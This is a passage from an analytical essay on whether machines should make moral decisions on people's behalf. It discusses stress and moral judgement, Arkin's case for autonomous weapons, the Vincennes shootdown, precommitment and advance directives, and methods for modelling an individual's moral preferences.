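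Starcke, Ludwig and Brand replicated the main result with a different source of stress, telling students that they would soon have to give a speech about their own intelligence. The stressed students made utilitarian choices in 42% of the dilemmas and the calm ones in 50%, a difference of fewer than two answers out of 20. The effect wasn't confined to personal dilemmas. The stressed students also took longer to answer, 7.1 seconds instead of 5.3, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal in *Stress potentiates decision biases* (Yu, 2016) that stress shifts people from deliberation to intuition.

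Later results are mixed. In *Moral judgment and hormones*, a systematic review, Freitas and Osório (2022) list a 2017 experiment on 50 men in which higher cortisol went with more altruistic choices, the opposite of what Starcke's group had found. A similar experiment in 2020 found no link. The reviewers also rated the stress experiments' methods poorly, giving them 29% to 43% of the possible points. *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making*, a review of 27 studies that used the Trier test, concludes that stress tends to make people more cooperative and generous.

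Differences between people may partly explain these inconsistent findings. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023), in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, gave participants a chance to cheat without being noticed. Stress made the relatively dishonest participants cheat more and the relatively honest ones cheat less. The average effect across both groups could therefore be near zero even if stress affected nearly everyone.

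The evidence that chronic (long-lasting) stress affects moral choices is weaker still. In *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed data on 197 students from which earlier researchers had concluded that chronic stress makes people less willing to act in dilemmas. The link was significant when Zou and colleagues reduced the students' answers on a six-point scale to "yes" or "no", but not when they used the full scale. They also found no significant link in a preregistered replication with 208 people, although neither sample was large enough to rule out a small effect.

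Even the best-supported result, that short-term stress makes people less utilitarian, doesn't show that stress makes moral judgement worse. Someone who believes it is wrong to push a man off a bridge, whatever the benefit, would say the stressed students judged slightly better. In *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*, Li and colleagues found that stressed people were more sensitive to moral norms, which doesn't sound like a breakdown of moral thinking. To show that stress corrupts judgement, a researcher would have to show that it moves people away from what they believe when calm. Starcke's and Youssef's experiments can't show this because they compared stressed people with other, calmer people.

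### Arkin's battlefield argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for machines based on human impairment. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he writes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain" and argues that armed robots may eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians.

Arkin gives three main reasons, all concerning human weakness, why robots might obey the law better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so when it is unsure whether someone is a fighter or a farmer, it can hold its fire and risk being destroyed. Its designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore or distort information that contradicts what they already believe. Arkin adds that robots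 will have better sensors, can combine information faster and could report soldiers' crimes. If robots did obey the law better, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them.

Arkin (2015) restricts the proposal a good deal. He wants such robots only for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, only alongside soldiers, and with a way for people to override them. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether the humanitarian benefit is achievable. His own laboratory had built only a prototype that it tested in simulation, and he acknowledges that telling fighters from civilians, or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, remains a profound technical challenge. (Who would be responsible for a wrongful killing is a separate question, for a later section.)

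Arkin's point about self-protection is strong, but it supports remote control as much as autonomy. Someone who operates an armed vehicle from a distant base isn't in danger either, and can also wait before firing. Arkin mentions that drone strikes with a human operator in charge have gone badly wrong, so distance doesn't guarantee restraint. Those cases also suggest that fear for one's own life is only one of several causes of wrongful killing.

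### The survey from Iraq

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes partly from a 2006 US Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting or kicking someone or destroying property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of both groups agreed that they should treat all civilians as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

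The survey also found that soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as soldiers with low levels. Anger may well have caused some of the mistreatment, but we can't tell from the survey how much, because heavy fighting could have both angered soldiers and given them more occasions for violence.

Much of what the survey documents reflects troops' opinions and failures of command rather than lapses of judgement in the heat of the moment. A soldier who tells a researcher, away from combat, that all civilians are insurgents is expressing an opinion. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines didn't agree that their leaders had made clear that they must not mistreat civilians, which is a failure of command. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot without emotions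 would still be exposed to both through the people who programme and command it.

The survey also fits Arkin's proposal poorly, because it shows soldiers often falling short in a kind of war where he would not yet replace them with robots. Iraq in 2006 was a counterinsurgency, and he would keep robots out of such wars because the fighters live among civilians.

### Iran Air flight 655

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. On the morning of 3 July, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the *Stark*, whose crew hadn't fired in time.

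At 10:17, Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and headed for Dubai on a route that passed over the *Vincennes*. The cruiser's radar picked it up almost at once. A crew member queried its transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft by a code, and received a civilian code. He then briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought this second code probably came from a military aircraft at the airport, because his equipment was still focused there. Someone checked the timetable of civilian flights but overlooked this one, which had left 27 minutes late.

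The crew sent repeated radio warnings. Some went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive, and nobody on board answered the others. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be civilian, but other crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The ship's recordings show that the airliner was climbing the whole time. The captain had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. The ship launched its missiles at 10:24, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

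The investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack they already expected. The crew's mistake was misreading the data, rather than expecting an attack. Suppose they were 90% sure that the aircraft was hostile (odds of 9 to 1), and that an airliner is 20 times as likely as an attacker to climb steadily. Seeing it climb should have cut the odds to 9 to 20, or about a 31% chance that it was hostile. But the crew misread the climb as a descent, so they got no benefit from this evidence.

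This is good evidence for Arkin, because the ship's computer recorded the altitude correctly while frightened people called out the wrong trend. But a machine can reach the same wrong answer from accurate data. If its designers had set it to start from a 99% probability of attack, the same evidence would have lowered that probability only to about 83%. A machine that treated the military code as decisive might have fired sooner than the captain did. And the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, later said that he had judged, correctly, that it was not a threat.

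Arkin lists the Patriot air defence system among the autonomous weapons that already exist. In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification, which was wrong even though fear and anger had played no part in it.

### Choosing without feelings

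Emotion can cloud judgement, but it also seems to help people decide well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who lacked normal emotional reactions after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the region that Arnsten describes. Many had normal intelligence and could discuss their options sensibly, but they made ruinous choices about money, work and relationships. Damasio proposed that emotions normally produce bodily signals, or "somatic markers", that steer people away from options that turned out badly before.

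Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this in 1994 with what became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks. In two of them, each card pays $100, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, so the player ends up $250 behind. In the other two, each card pays only $50, but every ten cards bring just $250 in losses, so the player ends up $250 ahead. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. In a later experiment, healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it.

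Critics have explained these results without somatic markers. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so their feelings may have followed from that knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty with the original game may have been abandoning a first impression rather than lacking a gut feeling.

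The task therefore doesn't show that bodily feelings guide good choices, although the patients' troubled lives still need an explanation. Starcke and colleagues (2011) cite two studies in which these patients were also more willing than healthy people to accept personal moral violations. One explanation is that they lack the usual aversion to doing harm. A designer who leaves emotion out of a machine can't assume that it will reason like a calm, decent person, and would have to find another way to supply what emotion contributes.

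### Experts who decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein began studying fire commanders in the 1980s to find out how they compare options under pressure, and found that they mostly didn't compare them. A commander recognised the fire as a familiar kind, and one course of action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out, and if he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan or went on to the next one. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

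In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but Klein attributed his unease to the fire not matching any pattern he knew. The feeling gave him useful information sooner than he could have worked out an explanation.

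Stories like this one can mislead, because people remember the hunches that saved lives better than the ones that came to nothing. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein on a 2009 paper in which they agreed on two conditions for trusting a hunch. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Burning buildings and chess positions meet the first condition, while long-term political events and the prices of individual shares mostly don't. They also agreed that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

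These conditions fit Arnsten's finding that well-rehearsed skills survive stress, and they help show which of a driver's intuitions to trust. A driver has judged thousands of gaps at junctions and seen each time whether the margin was comfortable, so a feeling that a gap is too short deserves some trust. Almost no driver has had enough near-fatal skids to learn from them. The captain of the *Vincennes* had similarly little practice, because few naval officers have had to tell an airliner from an attacker while gunboats were firing at them.

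Moral intuitions have more trouble meeting the conditions. Starcke and colleagues note that their everyday dilemmas, unlike the gambling tasks, gave no feedback on whether a decision was good. Life gives some feedback, since a person can see that a harsh remark hurt a friend and regret it. But someone who sacrifices one life to save several never finds out whether it was right, at least not in the way that a fire commander finds out about the basement.

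### Soldiers who don't shoot

Opponents of autonomous weapons point out that soldiers feel compassion as well as anger and fear. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that compassion restrains soldiers from killing, and that robots would lack it. A dictator whose troops might refuse to fire on a crowd could rely on robots to do it.

George Orwell described having a clear shot, during the Spanish Civil War, at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because a man in that state seemed too much like himself. The laws of war would have allowed him to shoot. Arkin measures success by how well robots obey those laws, so by his measure a robot that shot the man would have behaved perfectly, and Orwell's restraint has no value.

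Compassion also helps people stop others from breaking the law. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and the soldiers who were killing them, and got some of the villagers out. Fear or anger may have driven some of the soldiers, but Thompson's feelings on seeing the bodies helped him understand what was happening and intervene.

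No one knows how often compassion prevents a killing. The American historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than a quarter of riflemen fired their weapons in combat, and later writers took this as proof of a deep reluctance to kill. Other historians have since found little sign that Marshall collected the data he claimed to have. People also feel more compassion for some than for others. Arkin's list of the causes of atrocities begins with heavy losses and the desire for revenge, and the soldiers who want revenge are often those who cared most about the friends they lost.

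A designer could program a robot never to fire on anyone who is half dressed and running away. That robot would have spared Orwell's soldier, as Orwell did without a rule, but the rule wouldn't help in the next case that nobody had thought of.

### When to trust a feeling

Whether an emotion is a useful guide to a decision depends a good deal on its cause. Psychologists call an emotion integral if the matter being decided causes it, and incidental if something else does. The fire lieutenant's unease was integral because the heat of the room caused it. A soldier's rage at losing a friend yesterday is incidental when the soldier has to judge whether a man at today's checkpoint is armed. People can sometimes tell which kind of emotion is affecting them. A driver who notices that an argument at breakfast is making them pull into smaller gaps in traffic has good reason to wait for a larger one.

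An integral emotion can still mislead. The crew of the *Vincennes* feared the aircraft itself, but they had no experience that would have made them fear a fighter more than an airliner. Fear for one's own life is also a poor guide to how much risk other people should bear. A feeling is most useful when it comes from long practice in similar cases and prompts a step that the person can reverse. If the lieutenant's order had been wrong, little would have been lost because his crew could have gone back in, whereas the captain could not recall his missiles.

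Pressure harms judgement most when a person has to combine several facts in an unfamiliar way, with no time to check them and no sense of control. It harms practised responses much less. The laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect more than a small effect on ordinary decisions made with time to think.

None of this shows how well a machine would do. Suppose fear triples the share of emergencies in which drivers choose wrongly, from 2% to 6%. If the car's computer chooses wrongly in 10%, because emergencies contain things it has rarely encountered, the frightened driver is still the better choice. The computer's excellent record in ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal its higher error rate in emergencies.

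Even if people do worse under pressure, handing the decision to a computer is only one remedy. A lower speed limit gives drivers more time, training lets people practise for rare emergencies, and a clearer display of altitude might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*. Arkin himself welcomes the idea of systems that advise soldiers on ethical questions but leave the decision to them.

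## The argument for a machine that acts on one's considered moral views

A transplant surgeon got a phone call at 3 a.m. telling him that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive the kidney, because the chances of a successful transplant were falling. He was still groggy and had no time to look at his patients' charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), who heard this story from the surgeon, presume in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that he also liked some of his patients more than others.

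A hospital ethics committee would have more time, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that committees often meet too briefly to hear everyone and may listen to some members more than others. The same surgeon might be a better judge on a quiet afternoon, with the charts in front of him. If a computer had learned how he judges such cases at his best, it might pick the patient he would have picked that afternoon.

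### The argument and its gap

The surgeon's case suggests an argument for handing over some moral decisions:

1. A person's considered moral views are a better guide to what they should do than their reactions in the moment.
2. In an emergency, people often can't apply their considered moral views.
3. A machine could apply those views for them.
4. So in an emergency, handing the decision to such a machine expresses a person's agency better than reacting does.

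Arkin argues for military robots by measuring them against the laws of war. The argument in this section instead takes its standard from the person who hands over the decision. The machine only has to determine what that person thinks is right when they are thinking well, not what is morally right.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises. Suppose a passenger who knows nothing about the driver's moral views grabs the wheel and happens to steer where those views would have favoured. The result matches the driver's views but doesn't express the driver's agency, because the driver had no part in it. The argument works only if the machine acts on a person's moral views because that person knowingly gave it that job. A car that follows the average opinion of the manufacturer's customers doesn't meet this condition, even if its owner happens to agree with the average.

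Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give the AI a smaller role than this argument does. They would let the surgeon choose a patient and then compare his choice with the prediction of an AI trained on his own judgements in hundreds of cases. If the AI agreed, he could be more confident. If it disagreed, he would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague. "The doctor still has to decide," they write, at least for the foreseeable future.

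The surgeon had a few minutes, which is enough time to get this kind of advice, but a driver with a second and a half before a collision can't consult anything. The surgeon's case therefore illustrates the premises well but supports only letting a machine advise. The argument for letting it decide has to rest on emergencies that last seconds.

### What counts as a considered view

The philosopher John Rawls (1999) gave the standard account of considered judgements in *A Theory of Justice*. He describes them as the judgements in which our moral capacities are most likely to show themselves without distortion. He excludes judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgements are those of someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The surgeon had the ability and presumably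 the desire, but little opportunity at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that most people already accept a standard of this kind. People criticise others' moral judgements for resting on ignorance, confusion, strong emotion or bias, although they often fail to check their own for the same faults. Correcting these faults therefore holds people to their own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare this to language, where a tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar.

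A person's considered view can be one they have formed in good conditions, or one they would form in better conditions than they have ever been in. The American judge Thurgood Marshall relied on the second kind in 1976, when he argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI to make similar predictions about individuals.

A prediction of what a person would think if fully informed is less clearly that person's own view. Suppose the AI predicts that a fully informed surgeon would give priority to patients with young children, which he has always refused to do. He could reasonably reply that he doesn't hold this view yet. Giving him the missing information could settle the matter. If he considers it relevant and changes his mind, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think he should agree that his new judgement is closer to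 his real values. A machine that acts without asking should act only on views that its user has confirmed in this way.

Considered views can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that someone may have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly and still be confident in a gross mistake. Rawls expected some distortions to remain in considered judgements. He thought people should compare their judgements with general principles and revise both until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

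The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a well-known example in 1974. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although he sincerely believes that he ought to turn Jim in. When he has the chance to do so, he feels sympathy for Jim and lies to protect him. A machine that acted on Huck's considered views would have handed Jim over.

Huck's case shows that the first premise has exceptions. The premise is still a sensible general rule, because tiredness and panic don't tend to correct a person's moral mistakes. But it is easier to defend as a claim about what a person stands for than about what is right. If someone's calm opinions are cruel, a machine that follows them will act cruelly too, and more consistently than the person would have.

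### Binding oneself in advance

Precommitment means binding one's later self to a choice made under better conditions. The usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them and wrecking his ship. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. *The odyssey of Jon Elster* (O'Leary, 1987) describes how Elster, a social theorist, made this story central to his work as a model of how imperfectly rational people can guard against weakness they can predict.

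*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional claim that precommitment is a "cold" decision that prevents "hot" ones later. Seneca praised Julius Caesar for such a precaution. After winning the civil war, Caesar found letters that would have shown him who had sided with his enemy Pompey, and he burned them so they couldn't make him angry.

A person who gives a machine their moral views to act on is, like Ulysses, trying to avoid making decisions in the heat of the moment. But the ropes only had to stop Ulysses from going to the Sirens, whereas the machine has to choose what to do in situations its user never imagined. The user also has to be calm when making the earlier decision. Someone who sets a car's priorities in the week after a cyclist injured their child may be deciding in anger, and the car will keep acting on that decision after the anger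 has passed.

Medicine has a closer parallel in advance directives, which are instructions that patients leave in case they become unable to decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that the orthodox legal view gives these directives priority. If there is no directive, a surrogate should try to work out what the patient would have chosen, and should consider what would generally be good for the patient only when there is too little evidence of the patient's wishes. The argument for the machine has the same structure, with the machine as the surrogate.

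The standard objection is that a person may later want something different. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect leaves instructions not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later, she has dementia but enjoys gardening and music, and no longer cares about her intellect. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that a treatment decision made at that point can affect only her present and future, so her former interests shouldn't settle it.

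The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the directive. His *Autonomy and the Demented Self* distinguishes between seeing a patient with dementia as a demented person and seeing her as someone who has become demented in the course of a longer life. He thought that some interests matter even when the person can no longer feel them being satisfied. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, for example, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that patients who can still value things, such as their family, have current interests that should take priority. Seana Shiffrin thought that even the ability to make simple choices deserves protection.

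This dispute matters less for a driver in an emergency. A frightened driver still holds their moral views, as a sleeping person does, and will probably judge the outcome by them an hour later. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* takes the strict position that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only the desires they have now, but even this seems compatible with following the driver's considered views. The closest medical parallel is a patient under anaesthetic who told the surgeon beforehand what to do if the operation revealed something unexpected.

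But people can sometimes learn something about themselves from fear. A driver may calmly say that they would risk their own life to save a stranger, and then find in an emergency that they badly want to live. Their calm view may have been sincere but easy to hold, because nothing was at stake when they formed it. So it would make sense to let people change the machine's instructions after a frightening experience, once they have calmed down.

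The later self may also know something new, which is a more serious problem in an emergency. If Ulysses had seen that the mast was about to break, his crew would have ignored his shouts, because he had told them to. A driver who sees that the "child" in the road is a plastic bag has the same problem if the car accepts no correction. Giving the driver an override would solve this, but the driver could also use it in a panic.

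### Whose agency the machine expresses

People can hand a moral question to someone else without giving up their own views. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* describes deliberately leaving many moral questions, about subjects such as diet and fair trade, to better-informed people who broadly share the writer's outlook. The writer expects them to decide at least as well as he would "in ideal circumstances" nine times out of ten, and he occasionally checks their reasoning. A commenter on the post argues that people who program a machine to follow their morals still decide what is moral and hand over only the analysis and the action.

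Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, draws a related distinction between original and derivative decisions, and ties moral responsibility closely to the original ones. A driver's decision that the car should never endanger a pedestrian to protect its passengers looks like an original decision. The car's choice to brake instead of mounting the pavement derives from it. It is harder to call the machine's choice derivative if it has to settle a conflict that the driver's instructions don't cover.

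The argument also seems to underestimate some quick reactions. A panicked swerve may reveal little about a driver's values. But someone who has spent years learning to notice other people's distress may react kindly without thinking, and that reaction reflects their character at least as well as their answers to a questionnaire would. The fourth step is therefore more convincing for reflexes than for habits people have deliberately cultivated.

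### Conitzer's seven reasons

There are reasons besides emergencies to let machines make moral decisions. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2023) gives seven, along with the risk that comes with each. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of his examples.

| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake hard or swerve around a crash | No inherent limit on the harm, because nobody can review the decision in time |
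| Scale | A system decides which of millions of users see a sensitive advert | Limited if people regularly review a sample |
| Complex optimisation | A program matches many kidney donors with patients | Limited if people compare its solution with a human one |
| Better models of the world | A system proposes a drug whose effects people can't predict well | Significantly higher if people can't understand its reasons |
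| Transparency of process | A fixed system that nobody can bribe allocates organs or housing | Overruling it removes much of the benefit, but a ban on overruling makes it more dangerous |
| Poor human judgement in some conditions | An application blocks an unwise email after a night of drinking | Higher if nobody can review the decision, limited if another person can check it quickly |
| Economic efficiency | A health hotline decides which callers speak to a person | Limited if people regularly review its decisions |

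Only speed and poor human judgement directly support the argument from emergencies. In Conitzer's example of speed, an accident happens right in front of a self-driving car. Braking hard would put its occupants at some risk, while swerving might cause a collision with a car in the next lane. Returning control to an occupant who hasn't been watching the road would probably do little good. But speed is also the one reason for handing over a decision where Conitzer finds no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be. People can check such a machine only beforehand, for example by showing its user what it would do in a range of simulated emergencies.

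The email example shows how hard it can be to act on someone's considered views. A drunk person wants to email a friend to say that they don't trust the man she was just talking to and that she should "ditch him". The application may predict that the sender will regret the email in the morning. But if the sender has noticed a real danger, they would, when sober, want the warning to have reached her in time. To serve the sender's considered views, the application has to take into account what the sender knows while drunk.

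Complex optimisation is a problem for people who want machines only to advise. A kidney exchange matches patients with donors who are willing to give a kidney but are incompatible with the person they want to help. A large exchange has too many possible sets of matches for a committee to examine. The program could give the committee a shortlist, but if it did no moral reasoning, it might leave out the set the committee would have thought best. This problem doesn't arise for the surgeon at 3 a.m., who had one kidney to allocate and could consider his patients one by one.

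### A worked example

Suppose a car's computer reads an emergency correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that its fidelity is 85%, which means that when it has read the scene correctly, it makes the choice that its user's considered moral views would support 85% of the time. It then does what the user would endorse in

0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075

or about 81% of emergencies. If the user, acting under stress, does so 60% of the time, the machine makes 21 more endorsed choices in every 100 emergencies.

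All these numbers are invented. (The next section covers the fidelity that researchers have measured.) The 60% figure is rather pessimistic, since tossing a coin would give 50% when there are two options. The modest effects of stress in the laboratory wouldn't justify a figure that low, so it has to reflect a severe lack of time as well.

The most important assumption is that all errors cost the same. The machine errs in about 19 emergencies out of 100 and the person in 40. If the machine's errors were on average more than about 2.1 times as harmful as the person's, the person would be the better choice. (A later section deals with errors of unequal cost.)

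The calculation also assumes that the machine never makes the right choice by luck after misreading the scene, which slightly underestimates how often it chooses correctly. If there were only two options and it got half of these cases right by accident, its total would rise to about 83%.

Another assumption is that the machine does as well in emergencies as in the tests that produced the figures. If it read only 70% of emergencies correctly, it would make the endorsed choice 59.5% of the time and lose its advantage. If it read 95% correctly, it would lose its advantage only if its fidelity fell below about 63%. Smaller declines in both measures could also remove the advantage. If it read 80% of emergencies correctly and had a fidelity of 75%, it would do exactly as well as the person.

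Finally, the calculation assumes there is a choice the user would endorse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that people judge the same act differently on different days, or when the wording changes. If a user's considered views don't settle a case, the machine can't be faithful to them, and a measured fidelity of 85% would partly depend on when and how the researchers asked.

### Premeditation and reflex

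The philosopher Patrick Lin points out that we judge a programmed decision differently from a reflex. If a driver swerves away from a falling load and hits a motorcyclist, most people will see a panicked reaction. If a car made the same swerve because a programmer had instructed it to months earlier, it would look more like premeditated homicide. A person who acts on considered views through a machine may therefore be open to more blame than someone who just reacts.

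Germany's ethics commission on automated driving expressed a similar worry in 2017. It noted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. Courts judge this after the fact, considering the special circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could readily turn such judgments into a general rule in advance.

Planning a killing makes it worse largely because it shows a settled willingness to kill. A driver who instructs a car to do as little harm as possible shows a settled wish to avoid harm, even though the instruction will sometimes lead to someone's death. Hospitals similarly set rules in advance for which patients to treat first after a disaster. Some patients may die because of these rules, but few people would think better of a hospital that left its doctors to improvise.

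Lin is right that planning removes an excuse. A driver who panics and protects only themselves may deserve forgiveness, but someone who calmly instructs a car to sacrifice any number of pedestrians for its owner does not. This is a good reason to choose the instructions carefully, and perhaps for the law to forbid some of them, but not to prefer human reflexes, because a driver's lack of intent doesn't make the pedestrian any safer.

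Someone who could use a safer machine but decides in advance to rely on their own reflexes has also made a plan. They may not have chosen a victim, but they have knowingly accepted more harm. They can blame panic for what they do in the last second and a half before a crash, but not for their decision to drive themselves when they got into the car.

### Whether such dilemmas are too rare to matter

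The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that real cars will hardly ever face the choices in these thought experiments. A car would have to be unable to avoid a collision but still have enough control to choose whom to hit. It would also have to recognise the situation, which is difficult because sensors and predictions are uncertain. They concluded that these dilemmas shouldn't guide engineering or policy, and that designers should concentrate on avoiding harm.

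Suppose that one emergency in 100 involves a real moral choice, and that the worked example's figures apply to those. Of 10,000 emergencies, 100 would be dilemmas, and in these the machine would make about 21 more endorsed choices than the driver. The other 9,900 would require only a prompt, correct response, usually braking. If the machine responded correctly in 95% of these and the driver in 90%, the machine would handle 495 more correctly. If it were instead one percentage point worse than the driver, it would handle 99 fewer correctly, which would more than cancel out its moral advantage. A driver choosing a car should therefore care much more about how well it avoids collisions than about whose moral views it follows.

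Manufacturers can't ignore the dilemmas as easily as individual drivers can. If one occurred every billion miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one every 100,000 years on average. But Americans together drive more than three trillion miles a year, so if machines drove all those miles, they would face over 3,000 dilemmas a year. The cars would do something in each one, whether or not anyone had thought about it beforehand.

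Less dramatic moral choices are very common on the road. A driver chooses how much room to leave a cyclist, and how far to slow down beside parked cars when a child might run out. Each choice makes little difference, but, as Conitzer says of adverts, small effects add up over millions of decisions. The rarity objection doesn't apply to these choices, but the argument from emergencies doesn't fit them well, because a driver usually has time to apply their considered views. The machine's advantage would have to come from applying those views on every trip, even when its user is late for work.

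The objection that moral dilemmas are rare isn't a good one outside driving. Kidney donors often die without warning, and about 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, so surgeons routinely have to choose between patients. But a surgeon usually has a few minutes to consult a machine, and can still make the decision himself.

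## Putting a person's moral views into a machine

The 85% fidelity of the car's computer in the last section's worked example was an invented figure. A real figure depends on how designers put a person's moral views into a machine, and on which of the person's answers they compare the machine's answers with. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe one method that starts from principles and another that starts from judgements about cases, and they favour a hybrid.

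### Principles or examples

Programmers who start from principles give a computer general rules and the facts of a situation, and the computer works out what the rules require. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They don't settle what the robot should do when it can protect someone only by injuring the attacker. The philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, such as keeping promises and doing justice, allows for exceptions, but a computer would still need a way to determine which duty takes priority when two conflict.

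Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem with this approach is that philosophers disagree about which principles to use. Their disagreement matters less if the machine only has to follow its user, who can choose the principles. But few users could state principles precise enough to settle a conflict.

Programmers who start from examples don't need to specify any principles. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine asking perhaps 1,000 people to describe 100 moral problems each, and to say which acts are wrong in problems that others have described. A neural network would then look for patterns in the wording that predict people's verdicts. Because any word might matter, the network needs far more judgements than one person could supply. It also can't give reasons that people would recognise as reasons.

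Large language models partly avoid the need for data, since they have already learned from an enormous amount of text, and a user can describe their views to one in a few paragraphs. It is then hard to tell whether the model's answers reflect the user's views or those of people in general.

### The hybrid method

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method begins by asking people which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. The researchers clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that participants may have overlooked. They then check the edited list with new participants. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone wanted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success to count, and the vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about whether criminal records and dependants should count.

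The next step is to find out how much each feature counts. People are better at naming relevant features than at weighing them, so the researchers have them choose between patients. One patient might have longer to live, while the other has three young children. Participants can also flip a coin, which helps show which differences matter to them.

The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can judge them all. Researchers can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that how well this works depends on the researchers' assumptions about a person's preferences and on how much the person's answers vary.

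A computer then fits a model to some of a person's choices and tests it on the others. Because the model uses familiar features, people can see, for instance, that one patient's age decided the matter. The model may still oversimplify. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has been convicted of abusing them, and a model that only adds up fixed weights would not account for this.

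Finally, the researchers try to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. They can give some participants more information than others and measure how much the extra information changes participants' choices. They can vary the number of features they show. If a feature affects someone's choice only when there are nine to compare, that person may have been confused. They can also hide features such as race. A postcode may still reveal race, so they should check whether otherwise similar black and white patients are equally likely to get the kidney.

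Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they haven't tested all these corrections. Yet the argument for handing decisions over depends on them, because without them the machine reproduces the answers someone happened to give. A correction also has to suit the individual. If most people change their minds when they learn a fact, this surgeon probably would too, but that isn't certain.

### From choices to weights

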